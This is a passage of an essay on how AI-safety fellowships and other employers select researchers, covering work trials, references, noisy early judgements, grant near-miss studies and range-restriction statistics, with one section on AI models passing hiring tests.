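The first task samples more of the job than most work samples do, because applicants have to find their own problem. It also gives a chance to people whose CVs would not stand out. In one recent cohort, five of the eight fellows had little prior experience in interpretability. Nearly all recent fellows in the stream have published a paper at a leading machine learning conference as joint first author. But they had one of the field's most experienced supervisors, so the papers are weak evidence that the selection process works.

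In the same cohort, Nanda helped 8 to 10 of the people who missed the final eight turn their two-week projects into papers. So even after five weeks, the cut did not separate people who could produce a paper from people who couldn't. Nanda warns applicants that the assessment is still very noisy. Working in pairs must add to the noise, because it's hard to tell from a joint project who had the good ideas.

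Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran a much longer trial in 2018 to hire generalist research analysts, who would investigate questions such as how well its past grants had worked. Muehlhauser described the process in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*. Applicants who passed a CV screen took three paid remote tests and then had an interview. Open Philanthropy invited 17 people to a three-month trial in person, and 12 took part. It hired four of them, plus one applicant who was not asked to do the trial because their test results were so good.

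In most cases the staff did not feel they could judge a candidate well until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser doubted that even a better process would shorten this to much less than four to six weeks, so a four-week trial may be too short. Part of the difficulty was that the organisation had never done much of the work it was hiring for, so it had no finished examples to show candidates and no settled idea of what a good result would look like. Mentors in a preparadigmatic field are in much the same position, although the job in this case was not alignment research.

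The remote tests had a related problem. Open Philanthropy adapted some of them from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over several years. Staff thought these tests were fair and knew what a good answer looked like, but the tests didn't closely resemble the job. A new test, in which applicants assessed a possible grant, was closer to the job but may have favoured people who already knew certain ideas. An alignment programme that writes a realistic research task also risks rewarding applicants for having read the relevant blog posts.

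The trial was also hard to run. To handle 12 people at once, Open Philanthropy gave nearly all of them the same large project, an evaluation of its farm animal welfare programme. Candidates found the trial more stressful than the staff had expected. They had too little guidance and were unsure how the staff would judge their work. The trial was also expensive, because everyone received a salary and those who got no offer received three months' severance pay. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that the organisation would not repeat a trial of that size in 2019 and would probably try far fewer people, with each trial adapted to the person. This would be kinder to candidates but would make them harder to compare.

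The assessors took two months to feel confident in their judgments, and nobody has shown that they were right by then. They could not observe how the eight people they turned down would have done in the job, and Muehlhauser suspected that several unsuccessful candidates could excel at Open Philanthropy in future. The fifth hire also complicates the case for long trials, since a few hours of remote testing had been enough to convince the assessors.

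The Centre for Effective Altruism used a shorter trial task to hire software engineers. Of 85 applicants, 48 passed an initial sift, and 45 of those passed a screening interview. After some withdrawals, 35 people attempted the task and 8 passed. Of the three stages, the task eliminated the largest share of the candidates who reached it, while the interview eliminated almost nobody.

The Centre then checked whether facts on a CV could have predicted who would pass the task. It looked at years of experience, senior or managerial job titles, work at a leading technology company, highest degree and number of typos. None had a statistically detectable relationship with passing, but with only eight passes this is weak evidence that they don't matter. The data were consistent with a job at a leading technology company cutting the odds of passing to a tenth or multiplying them by 20.

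The trial task's results could be unrelated to CVs either because the task measured a real skill that CVs miss or because the results were random. To tell which, the Centre would have needed to know how people who passed and people who failed later performed in the job, but it hired only about three people.

### How well samples of work predict later work

In theory, a sample of the job should predict job performance well, because the test is part of what the employer wants to predict. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) gives this as the main rationale for work samples. For many years the evidence seemed to support it. A 1984 estimate put the correlation between work samples and job performance at 0.54, which made them look like one of the best methods available.

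Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005), in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, went back to the original studies and got lower figures than the 1984 estimate. Nobody had kept a list of the studies behind that estimate. In the studies they could check, the average validity was 0.26, or 0.33 after they corrected for noise in the performance ratings. Adding a work sample to a cognitive ability test raised the combined validity by only 0.06. They could not correct that gain for range restriction, but it is far smaller than people who trust only observation would expect.

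Some of the studies that Roth and colleagues left out are at least as relevant to fellowships. In these, the person who rated someone's job performance had also run the work sample or knew its result. The six correlations of this kind averaged 0.69. A rater who thinks well of someone because of a test will tend to see good performance afterwards, so the test seems to predict performance far better than it does.

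In alignment fellowships, the same mentor usually marks the trial task, picks the fellow, supervises the project and then rates it. If the final ratings match the trial scores, that will be partly because the mentor is agreeing with their own first impression. A rating from a researcher who had never seen the trial task would be a much better check.

Almost all the evidence also comes from people who already had the job, with only one of the correlations coming from a study of applicants. Roth and colleagues classified jobs by complexity, from unskilled work up to science, and found no clear trend, so there is no reason to think work samples do better or worse for researchers than for electricians.

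A fellowship would most like to know whether a good trial task still predicts anything five or ten years later. This meta-analysis doesn't show that, because Roth and colleagues did not break their results down by the time between the test and the rating. Average validity was lower in studies published after 1982 than in earlier ones (0.25 compared with 0.31), but that comparison is between older and newer studies, so it doesn't show whether a test's predictions become less accurate as a career goes on.

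### What a task of a few hours leaves out

How well a work sample predicts job performance is limited by the part of the job it covers. According to HR-Guide's *Personnel Selection*, work samples predict performance less well in jobs where a single task takes days or weeks. The guide offers no data, but the claim is plausible for research, where tasks often take months.

The most obvious skill missing from most tests is choosing a problem. The examiner has already found a question that can be answered in the time allowed, and finding one can be much of the difficulty in real research. Nanda's task lets applicants choose their own problem, but someone with 12 hours will sensibly pick one small enough to finish. People who do that well may not be good at picking a problem worth a year's work.

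Persistence is also hard to see in a short test. Research projects often go badly for weeks, and some people keep thinking clearly while others get discouraged or start to fool themselves about their results. An applicant who is stuck for three hours of a four-hour test gets a low score, regardless of how they would have handled the problem the next morning.

Short tasks also test only an easy version of the ability to change direction. An applicant who gives up on a plan after two hours loses very little, but a researcher who does so after four months may lose a paper and may have to tell a supervisor that their idea was wrong. It is still useful to know whether someone recognises a dead end when little is at stake, and a short task can show that.

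A simple model shows how much these omissions could matter. Suppose research performance is the sum of four abilities: carrying out experiments, choosing problems, persisting and changing direction. If they are unrelated and equally important, a perfect test of carrying out experiments would have a validity of 0.5 (one divided by the square root of four), and a more realistic test with a reliability of 0.8 would have a validity of 0.45. The abilities are probably related, which would raise these figures, but better marking could not make up for the abilities the task leaves out.

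This supports the view that longer observation reveals more, but not the stronger claim that only observation is of much use, because a test with a validity of 0.45 would be one of the better methods known. A few hours of work can also identify fairly well who can't carry out experiments at all.

### References as second-hand observation

Few programmes can watch every applicant for months, but someone else may already have done so. References therefore appeal to people who believe in observation, and the poor record of recommendation letters is a problem for their view.

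*A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014) pooled research on how well letters predict outcomes including grades, degree completion and, for graduate students, research productivity. According to NeoAcademic's summary, *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014), letters predicted outcomes weakly and generally added little to test scores and grades. They did slightly improve predictions of which graduate students would finish their degrees, perhaps because finishing depends more on motivation. The evidence is also limited, because most of the analyses pooled only five or six studies and the largest pooled 16.

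Recommendation letters are weak evidence of talent because applicants choose their own referees, and people who could write only a lukewarm letter often decline. The letters that do get written are nearly all praise, and their tone may depend more on the writer's personality than on the applicant's ability.

Hiring managers in alignment could fairly reply that they distrust such letters too. They value references from people whose standards they know, and knowing the standards removes a lot of noise. Suppose referees' ratings would have a validity of 0.5 if all referees were equally generous. If differences in generosity add as much variance to the ratings as everything else combined, the validity falls to about 0.35. A reader who knows how generous each referee is can subtract the difference and restore the validity to 0.5.

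Some results fit this account. *What aspects of letters of recommendation predict performance in medical school?* (2014) concluded that letters were of limited value to admissions committees, because very few of their features predicted how students would do. But students were more likely to join an honour society if a letter ranked them as the best among their peers or came from an employer or supervisor, who would have overseen their work. This is only suggestive, because a few features will look predictive by chance when researchers examine many. The fixed-scale ratings in the study by Hall and colleagues provide firmer support.

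MATS has moved in this direction. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, referees fill in a set form instead of writing a letter, and the programme contacts them for only some of the applicants who reach its second stage.

Relying on trusted referees shuts out applicants who haven't met one, a problem already seen among Grove and Wu's applicants from abroad. Networks can matter a lot even without references. Open Philanthropy marked its work tests without knowing whose they were, and 90% of the 58 people who did best had heard of the job through several sources in its existing networks. Those networks may have contained the strongest candidates, or the tests may have rewarded familiarity with ideas that circulate there.

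### When AI can do the trial task

A trial task is useful only if the result reflects the applicant's ability, and AI has made that much less certain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

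Many trial tasks fall in this range, including the MATS coding assessment, which takes three to five hours. The agents may well succeed more often on trial tasks than on OpenAI's own work. A trial task has to make sense to an outsider, come with complete instructions and have a result that someone can mark, which also makes it easier for an agent. Even an agent that would fail alone can help an applicant a great deal.

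Anthropic ran into the problem early, because its own models kept passing its hiring test for performance engineers, who make AI systems run faster. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes the attempts to keep the test useful. From early 2024, applicants had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip, and they could use AI, as they would in the job. More than 1,000 people took the test. Anthropic hired several of the team's best engineers straight from an undergraduate degree based on their results.

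By May 2025 more than half the applicants would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The next version, Claude Opus 4, beat almost all of them within the time limit. Hume found the point where it began to struggle and made that the start of a new, two-hour test. This worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour. By the end of the second hour it had matched the best human score, set by someone who had made heavy use of an earlier Claude.

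Hume next tried a harder problem taken from real work at Anthropic, but Claude solved that too, probably because engineers elsewhere had written a lot about similar problems. Hume finally succeeded with a set of strange puzzles in a tiny programming language, which resembled nothing in the job. Opus 4.5 failed the one Hume gave it, and early scores matched the quality of applicants' past work quite well. Hume wondered how long the new test would last, and it may not last very long given how quickly OpenAI's figures rose in 2026.

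Hume regretted losing the realism of the original test, and the problem extends beyond one company. The main argument for work samples is that they resemble the job. If AI can do the parts of the job that fit into a few hours, a designer who wants to keep AI from solving the test has to make the tasks less like the job, and the resulting puzzles are closer to an ability test than to a work sample.

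One alternative is to ban AI. MATS forbids applicants to use language models to write any part of their application unless a particular test or form allows it, and may disqualify people who break the rule. But a ban is hard to enforce. Suppose a model working alone scores better than nearly every human, and one applicant in ten secretly uses it. A programme that takes the top 5% could then fill almost every place with people who cheated. A ban also means testing people without tools they would use every day in the job.

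Testing applicants in person makes a ban on AI use enforceable. Hume found that Claude could solve Anthropic's live interview questions too, so the benefit comes from the supervision, not the questions. But supervised tests have to be short. Hume had chosen a take-home test partly because a 50-minute interview leaves little time to understand an unfamiliar system or build tools for studying it, and because people work differently when watched. Supervised testing therefore makes it even harder to observe how someone chooses a problem or deals with failure. It is also expensive when applicants live all over the world.

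The remaining choice is to allow AI and judge what people achieve with it. Nanda strongly encourages applicants to use language models, arguing that the task should show how well they would do research with the tools they would really have. Applicants are responsible for the quality of their work, and Nanda rejects write-ups that read like careless AI output.

The risk is that AI makes everyone's work look the same. If AI halves the real differences between applicants' results on a test with a reliability of 0.8, and the noise in the marking stays the same, the reliability falls to 0.5. Hume considered asking applicants to do substantially better than Claude could alone, but worried that they would spend half their time reading the problem while Claude got far ahead, and that they might do best to leave the work to Claude.

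People still differ in how well they use AI. The organisations that MATS interviewed reported that senior engineers notice and correct bad program designs from AI, while junior engineers often accept its output and produce code that someone later has to rewrite. A test that allows AI could pick up this difference if the markers looked for it. But Hume found that much of the work left for Anthropic's engineers, such as difficult debugging, designing systems and working out how to check that they are correct, is hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context. A colleague who has worked with someone for several months has had the time and shared context to judge how well they do this work.

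## The case that early judgements are mostly noise

Even a colleague who has watched someone work for months may badly misjudge how good that person's research will be in five years. Sceptics think all early judgements are this unreliable, and that selectors should therefore put little trust in their rankings of candidates.

### Rejections of people who later succeeded

Lawrence Chan, who worked at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, made this argument in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023). Chan had met people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or another programme rejected them.

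Chan's main complaint about applications is that they contain little information. UC Berkeley expects reviewers in the first round of its AI PhD admissions to spend only about ten minutes on each application. Even a full day of interviews covers just a few hours of someone's thinking, and the result depends partly on luck, such as whether the applicant has recently solved a similar coding problem or performs well at 8 a.m. Research taste is especially hard to judge because almost everyone's first research ideas are poor. First impressions at conferences provide even less information and are more easily swayed by charm, appearance and reputation.

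Chan thinks doing badly in a job or a long trial is better evidence, but still not strong, because the same person may do well under another manager or in another kind of research. Beth Barnes, who ran the Alignment Research Center's evaluations project, told Chan that extended work trials had left a lot of uncertainty. How well people did seemed to depend heavily on whether they worked from the office and how much attention Barnes had put into managing them. A longer trial reduces the effect of bad days but not of bad management. Barnes cared most about how fast someone would improve, which is harder to see than how good they already are.

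Chan and Barnes had both faced plenty of discouraging judgements. In 2015 a workshop organiser told Chan, then a student, that Chan was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety. OpenAI rejected Chan's internship applications in 2017 and 2018 without an interview. Barnes spent most of a research internship stuck on what turned out to be a silly bug, and concluded that technical research was a bad fit. Later an AI lab declined to extend Barnes's fixed-term role and instead offered a very junior job as an operations assistant.

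These stories show that early rejections don't have to end a research career, which is what Chan wanted discouraged applicants to hear. But we can't use them to estimate how often rejections are wrong, because everyone telling them succeeded. Nobody collected stories from people who were told the same things and then did poor work.

Stories of rejected applicants who later excelled would also be common if selection worked well, because even with a perfect test, selectors have to turn away excellent people when there are too few places. To tell good selection from bad, we would need to know how often accepted applicants succeed and how often rejected ones do.

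### One researcher's ratings of 60 newcomers

Chan's post includes a small dataset from an anonymous senior safety researcher, who listed people they had met before 2021 and guessed how promising each had seemed at the time. The researcher then rated how promising each seemed now, often after looking up what the person had done since. Sixty of these people had been junior and already motivated by AI safety when they met. On a ten-point scale, the average change in rating was 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The two people with the highest later ratings had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

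The average change is close to zero, so the researcher was neither too generous nor too harsh overall. But the average doesn't measure how accurately the researcher judged individuals, because large rises and large falls cancel out.

A typical change of 1.37 points may be large or small, depending on how much the ratings vary between people. If the early and later ratings have the same standard deviation, s, the variance of the changes is 2s² × (1 − correlation). Rearranging this gives

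correlation = 1 − 1.37² / (2s²)

The researcher didn't report s, but said that most of the ratings were between 5 and 8. If "most" means nine in ten, and the ratings were normally distributed around the middle of that range, s is about 1.2 and the correlation is about 0.35. If it means two in three, s is about 2 and the correlation is about 0.77. A correlation of 0.35 would make a single meeting roughly as predictive as a work sample, while 0.77 would be far above Sackett and colleagues' estimate for any single method. These figures alone therefore don't show that the early ratings were noisy.

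The detail about the two best people is more informative. If the correlation were 0.77 and the ratings were normally distributed, the chance that either of the top two had started below average would be only about 2%. With a correlation of 0.35, it would be nearly 40%. This favours the lower figure, although the inference depends on only two people and on what the researcher meant by "below average".

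Another difficulty is that one person made both sets of ratings at the same time. Knowing how someone turned out can bias the rater's memory of how they first seemed, which would make the early judgements look better than they were. A lasting preference for a certain style of research would have the same effect, since it would raise the same people's ratings for both dates. But the later ratings, which often relied on an online search, must also contain errors, and those lower the correlation without showing that the early ratings were wrong.

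People who had seemed most promising mostly stayed level or slipped a little, while those who had seemed least promising tended to rise. Any imperfect measure produces this pattern, known as regression to the mean. The researcher did not take the numbers too seriously, but admitted to being "pretty bad at identifying great people from a single meeting" when those people are junior. This claim is narrower than Chan's because it concerns only the very best people and judgements from a single meeting, one of the weakest methods of assessment.

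### What a near miss does to a career

Records of scientific careers don't rely on memory, and some allow a comparison that is close to an experiment. Research funders score large numbers of applications and fund those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike, except that only those above it got the money.

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants who narrowly won an early-career grant in the Netherlands with those who narrowly lost. The Matthew effect is the tendency of success to bring more success. According to Chemistry World's *Award success can mean picking up twice the funding over a decade*, the narrow winners gathered more than twice as much funding over the next eight years as the narrow losers, and were 1.5 times as likely to have become full professors. Reviewers in later contests rated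 the winners more highly, and 60% of the winners applied again, compared with 40% of the losers.

Two equally able people can end up with very different careers because of their environment, for example because only one of them got an early grant. No assessor could have predicted that gap by examining the people more carefully. An early judgement can also cause the success it predicts. Suppose a funder tosses a coin to choose between equally good applicants, and later 45% of the winners but only 30% of the losers become professors. The coin toss would then have a validity of about 0.15 for predicting who becomes a professor.

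How much this matters depends on the funder and the criterion. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with nearly 110,000 applications to 14 programmes, run by six funders in Europe and North America. Close to the line, 20% of funded applicants later won another grant from the same funder, compared with 18% of unfunded applicants. Among all applicants, the figures were 26% and 15%. Most of that wider gap therefore came from differences between the people, not from the first grant, which suggests that reviewers can see something real when applicants are not neck and neck. (Since the same funder's reviewers awarded the later grants, they may only have been consistent in their tastes.)

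A British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, found that winners of early grants later raised more research income but overall had no better academic output. Women were the exception, as their citations improved more if they won an award. So a programme that judges its success by its alumni's later grants is more likely to be measuring its own influence than a programme that counts their citations.

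In the United States, scientists who narrowly missed a grant even seemed to do better work than those who narrowly won one. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, followed junior scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for a National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant worth $1.3 million on average over five years. Before the decision, the narrow winners and narrow losers were statistically indistinguishable. Over the next five years, the two groups published about the same number of papers per person, but 16.1% of the losers' papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

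These percentages cover only people who stayed active in the NIH system, and a near miss raised the chance of disappearing from it permanently by 12.6 percentage points. If mainly the weaker losers gave up, those who remained would look impressive even if failure had taught them nothing. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed winners who had many papers but few highly cited ones, until the same share of each group remained. The losers still did better, so Wang and colleagues concluded that the setback itself had probably improved their work.

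That correction may not go far enough. Suppose that of 100 losers, only the ten with the best papers apply again, while 20 of 100 winners apply again regardless of how their papers are doing. Removing the worst ten of those 20 leaves people from roughly the better half of all winners, who will still look worse than the top tenth of the losers. Traag and colleagues showed this with a simulation. They also found the losers' advantage in their own data, but it disappeared when they counted everyone near the line, including people who never applied again. Selection therefore explains the advantage better than the idea that failure makes people stronger.

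The similar results on either side of the funding line are weak evidence for the sceptics, because people with almost the same score should do about equally well even if the scores are excellent. It is more relevant to compare narrow losers with clear winners, whose scores were well above the line. Wang and colleagues found that clear winners had substantially better records than narrow losers beforehand, yet the two groups did about equally well over the following ten years. This comparison again includes only the narrow losers who persisted, so it doesn't show that the reviewers' scores had no predictive value. In Traag and colleagues' data, funded applicants as a whole had more highly cited papers than unfunded ones both before and after the decision.

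### Top performers who were not top juniors

In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed data on more than 34,000 adult top performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates and the world's best chess players. They concluded that exceptional young performers and exceptional adults are largely different people, and that in sport and chess nearly 90% of the two groups do not overlap.

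The sports figures illustrate the calculation. Most junior internationals (82%) never compete internationally as adults, and most adult internationals (72%) did not do so as juniors. So 18 out of every 100 junior internationals reach the adult level. Those 18 are 28% of the adult internationals, which means there are about 64 adults. The two groups together contain about 146 different people, and 12% of them competed at both levels.

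Even good prediction would produce a similarly small overlap when both groups are tiny. Suppose early and later performance follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.6, which would be excellent for a selection method. Only about 19% of the people in the top 1% early on would be in the top 1% later, and about 90% of the people in the two groups combined would belong to only one. Güllich and colleagues also report that the odds of becoming an adult international are 49 times as high for junior internationals as for other young athletes. Most adult internationals still come from the second group, because it contains more than 99% of young athletes.

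Unequal group sizes can exaggerate the result further. According to the review, children in the top 1% for cognitive ability and adults in the top 5% for earnings are 99% different people. But the second group is five times as large as the first, so the figure would be 80% even if all those children became top earners. Also, few of the children would have chosen their careers purely to maximise their salaries.

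A more surprising claim is that, among top adult performers, the very best had been worse when young than those just below them. The chess players who ranked in the world's top three over a recent nine-year period had peak ratings 48 points higher than players ranked fourth to tenth, but at age 14 their ratings had been 62 points lower. Early in their careers, 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had a lower citation ranking than 1,595 nominees who never won. The chess comparison involves only 24 players, though the pattern also appears among hundreds of athletes.

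Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes the researcher Michel Nivard calling this negative relationship "the mechanical consequence of selection". Suppose people enter the elite when their early and later achievements, each scored out of ten, add up to at least 15. Someone who scored 5 early on needs a 10 later, while someone who scored 9 needs only a 6. Within the elite, lower early scores then go with higher later scores, even if early success predicts later success in the wider population. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* uses simulations and data from chess and athletics to show that selection alone can weaken or reverse the apparent value of early predictors.

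Güllich and colleagues reply that restriction of range and regression to the mean can't explain a negative relationship. This is true if adult performance alone decides who enters the sample, since the correlation should then shrink towards zero but stay positive. But it can turn negative if early success also affects who gets in. That seems likely in science, where a strong early record helps someone get a post and the resources to do work worth nominating. Without data on everyone who started out, it is hard to say how much of the negative relationship would remain after accounting for this selection.

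Some of the 72% no doubt developed late. Güllich and colleagues found that world-class athletes had typically played two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence, and that Nobel laureates had more experience outside their own discipline than winners of national awards. If the same is true in alignment, a programme that rewards fast early progress in one speciality will miss people who spent those years learning something else. However, these findings also come from comparisons within the elite, and a 14-year-old chess player has much more time to change than a fellowship applicant in their twenties.

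### Stable differences that are hard to see early

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) is the best evidence for the role of luck in research, and also the best reply to the view that luck is nearly everything. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and measured each paper's impact by its citations after ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. For someone who writes 50 papers, there is therefore only a one in ten chance that the most-cited one is among the first five. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work after Yale had forced him to retire.

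Most of the physicists published their best-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers because they wrote more papers in those years. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citations at random among each person's papers, the timing looked the same, so the pattern isn't evidence that ability declines with age.

One could conclude that research is a lottery in which every paper is a ticket. Sinatra and colleagues tested this idea and rejected it, because the most successful papers tended to come from people whose other papers had also done well. They proposed instead that

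citations to a paper = Q × p

where p is the luck of the project, drawn from the same distribution for everyone, and Q is a number that belongs to the scientist. Q seems to be stable. For 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each, they estimated it separately from the first and second halves of the career, and in 95% of cases the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce.

In this model, luck (p) varies much more than Q, with variances of 0.93 and 0.21 on a logarithmic scale. A physicist whose Q is one standard deviation above average can expect about 1.6 times as many citations as an average physicist with equal luck. But if each writes one paper, the average physicist's paper will have more citations about 37% of the time. The table shows how quickly averaging over papers reveals the difference between people, based on these two variances.

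| Papers averaged | Share of the variation due to luck | Correlation with the scientist's Q | Correlation with the impact of the next paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 47% | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 8% | 0.96 | 0.41 |

So a sceptic can be right that an applicant's one paper mostly reflects luck, even if people differ more than the sceptic thinks. The choice of criterion also matters. As the last column shows, even a selector who knew everyone's Q exactly would predict the impact of a single paper with a correlation of only 0.43. A programme that checks its choices against one fellowship project could easily decide that its selectors are useless when they are quite good at finding people who will do well over a career.

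Predicting an applicant's later work is harder than the first row suggests, because nobody can know a new paper's ten-year citations. But selectors don't have to rely on papers. In the studies described earlier, Mathematical Olympiad scores and referees' ratings predicted later output, which suggests that at least something about a person's prospects is visible at the start.

Q may not measure ability. Sinatra and colleagues point out that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected something else, such as a person's education or institution, and the Dutch grants show how an early advantage can persist. If the rival schools in alignment cite different work, a newcomer's Q would also depend partly on which school grew. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) goes further and argues that no talent is needed at all. In its model, scientists cite a few papers at random and copy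 some of the references they find there, so papers that already have citations collect more. An extended version of the model could also explain why some scientists have many highly cited papers. This weakens the case for hidden talent but doesn't rule it out.

The physicists also all had careers of at least 20 years, so we can't tell from the data whether people who left early had a low Q or bad luck with their first few papers. A stable average can also hide large changes. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) models how impact changes within a career, including bursts when someone produces several of their best works close together. A selector who meets someone just before such a burst will underrate them, and one who meets them during it may expect too much.

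## Whether weak correlations among the admitted mean that selection fails

Many of the discouraging results about tests, including those of Hall and colleagues in biology, come from studying people a programme had already selected. A selection committee wants to know how well a test sorts applicants, but researchers can usually check only how well it sorts the people who got in, which can be very different.

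### How selection hides a test's value

Suppose 1,000 people take a fellowship's coding test and the fellowship admits the 100 with the highest scores. The fellows all scored well, so their scores differ much less than those of the full 1,000, which is called range restriction. But the fellows still differ about as much as anyone else in motivation, luck and the supervision they get. Test scores therefore account for a smaller share of the differences in performance among the fellows than they would among all 1,000, although the test hasn't changed.

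The usual formula for the size of the effect is known as Thorndike's Case II, after the psychologist Robert Thorndike:

correlation among the admitted = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here r is the test's validity among all applicants, and u is the standard deviation of scores among the admitted divided by the standard deviation among applicants. If applicants' scores are normally distributed and the fellowship takes the top 10%, u is 0.41. A validity of 0.30 then gives a numerator of 0.123 and a denominator of 0.962, so the correlation among the fellows is about 0.13.

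Analysts normally know the correlation among the admitted, c, and want the validity among applicants, so they run the formula backwards:

validity among applicants = (c / u) / √(1 − c² + c² / u²)

Putting in 0.13 and 0.41 gives back 0.30.

Scrapping the test would make selection worse, even though its correlation of 0.13 with the fellows' performance accounts for less than 2% of the variation. The fellows' scores average 1.75 standard deviations above the applicant mean, so they should perform 0.53 standard deviations better, on average, than applicants chosen at random.

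Case II assumes that the programme selected on the test alone and that performance rises linearly with the score, with the same scatter at every point. Under those conditions, selection lowers the correlation but does not change the slope. Among the fellows, an extra standard deviation on the test (measured on the applicants' scale) still goes with an extra 0.30 standard deviations of performance.

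### When one strength makes up for another

Few fellowships select on one test, so someone with a mediocre score can get in because of an excellent reference or research proposal. The biomedical PhD programme at Vanderbilt University, for example, had no minimum test score, but a low scorer had to excel in at least one other part of the application, according to Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues (2017) in *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School*.

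This kind of selection lowers the correlation by more than Case II corrects for. Suppose a test and a second quality are unrelated among applicants, each has a validity of 0.30, and a programme admits the top 10% on their sum. An applicant with an average test score needs to be at least 1.81 standard deviations above average on the second quality to be admitted, while one who scored that far above average on the test needs only to be average on the second quality.

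Among all applicants, expected performance differs by 0.54 standard deviations between those two test scores. Among those admitted, the average scorers have a mean of 2.21 on the second quality, and the high scorers have a mean of 0.80. As a result, expected performance is 0.66 standard deviations above the applicant mean for the average scorers and 0.78 for the high scorers, a gap of only 0.12.

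The correlations arise because selecting on the sum of the two qualities cuts the variance of that sum to 0.169 of its value among applicants but leaves the variance of their difference unchanged. Each quality's variance among the admitted is therefore (0.169 + 1)/2, or 0.585, and their covariance is (0.169 − 1)/2, or −0.415. The qualities, which were uncorrelated among applicants, correlate at −0.71 among the admitted. The test's covariance with performance is 0.30 × 0.585 − 0.30 × 0.415, or 0.051. Dividing by the standard deviations of the test (0.765) and performance (0.922) gives a correlation of 0.07.

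The selection has gone well. These fellows should perform 0.74 standard deviations above the average applicant, compared with 0.53 when the programme used the test alone, yet the test now looks even less predictive of performance among those admitted.

The correlation turns negative if the second quality's validity is sufficiently higher than the test's. In the covariance above, the first term is the test's contribution, and the second is the reduction that arises because admitted people with high scores tend to have less of the second quality. With a test validity of 0.30, the reduction exceeds the contribution once the second quality's validity passes about 0.42. The programme is then weighting the two equally when it should give the second quality more weight, so it admits people with high test scores who have too little of the more important quality.

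| Selection rule (top 10% admitted) | Validity of the test among applicants | Validity of the second quality | Test's correlation with performance among the admitted | Case II's estimate of the test's validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 0.30 | – | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Sum of both | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Sum of both | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sum of both | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
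| Sum of both | 0 | 0.30 | −0.17 | −0.22 |

Case II can't correct this. It scales a correlation up to allow for the narrower spread of scores, so a zero correlation stays at zero and a negative one becomes more negative. It also assumes that the slope is the same among the admitted as among applicants, which is false here. In the second row, an extra standard deviation on the test goes with only 0.09 standard deviations of performance among the admitted, compared with 0.30 among applicants.

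The last row is a little surprising. Under this rule, a worthless test would show a clearly negative correlation among the admitted, so a correlation of zero would be evidence that the test has some validity. This inference holds only if the second quality predicts performance, because the correlation would also be zero if neither quality did.

### The dispute over GRE scores

American universities have argued for years about the GRE (Graduate Record Examinations), a set of standardised tests for applicants to graduate school. For *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups* (2019), Miller, Zwickl and colleagues gathered records on 3,962 students who entered 24 US physics PhD programmes between 2000 and 2010, about 13% of all entrants in those years. They used undergraduate grades, three GRE scores (mathematics, verbal and physics), the programme's ranking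 tier and the student's background to predict who finished the degree. Their method, logistic regression, estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome.

Undergraduate grades predicted completion in all four groups of students. The mathematics score predicted it in two groups, and the verbal and physics scores predicted it in none. Among US students, men at the 90th percentile in mathematics were 9 percentage points more likely to finish than men at the 10th, and for women the gap was 12 points. The gap for the physics test was 7 points and was not statistically significant.

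Weissman (2019), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, accused them of elementary statistical errors. One was controlling for the programme's tier. A student with low scores at a top-ranked programme probably had some other strength that got them in, so comparing students within a tier brings in the compensating selection described above. Even if a programme admits as many as half of its applicants, choosing those with the highest sum of two unrelated qualities, those qualities will correlate at −0.47 among the people admitted.

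Weissman also objected to testing the scores one at a time. The mathematics and physics scores correlate at 0.55 in this sample, which makes it hard to estimate their separate effects, so each can look doubtful even when their combined effect is clear. Weissman put the combined effect at 4.5 standard errors from zero, far more than chance would produce. On the original estimates, a US student near the top on both tests would be about 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to finish than one near the bottom on both. The difference between students with undergraduate averages of 3.0 and 4.0 was 12 to 14 points, and Miller and colleagues treated undergraduate average as a robust predictor.

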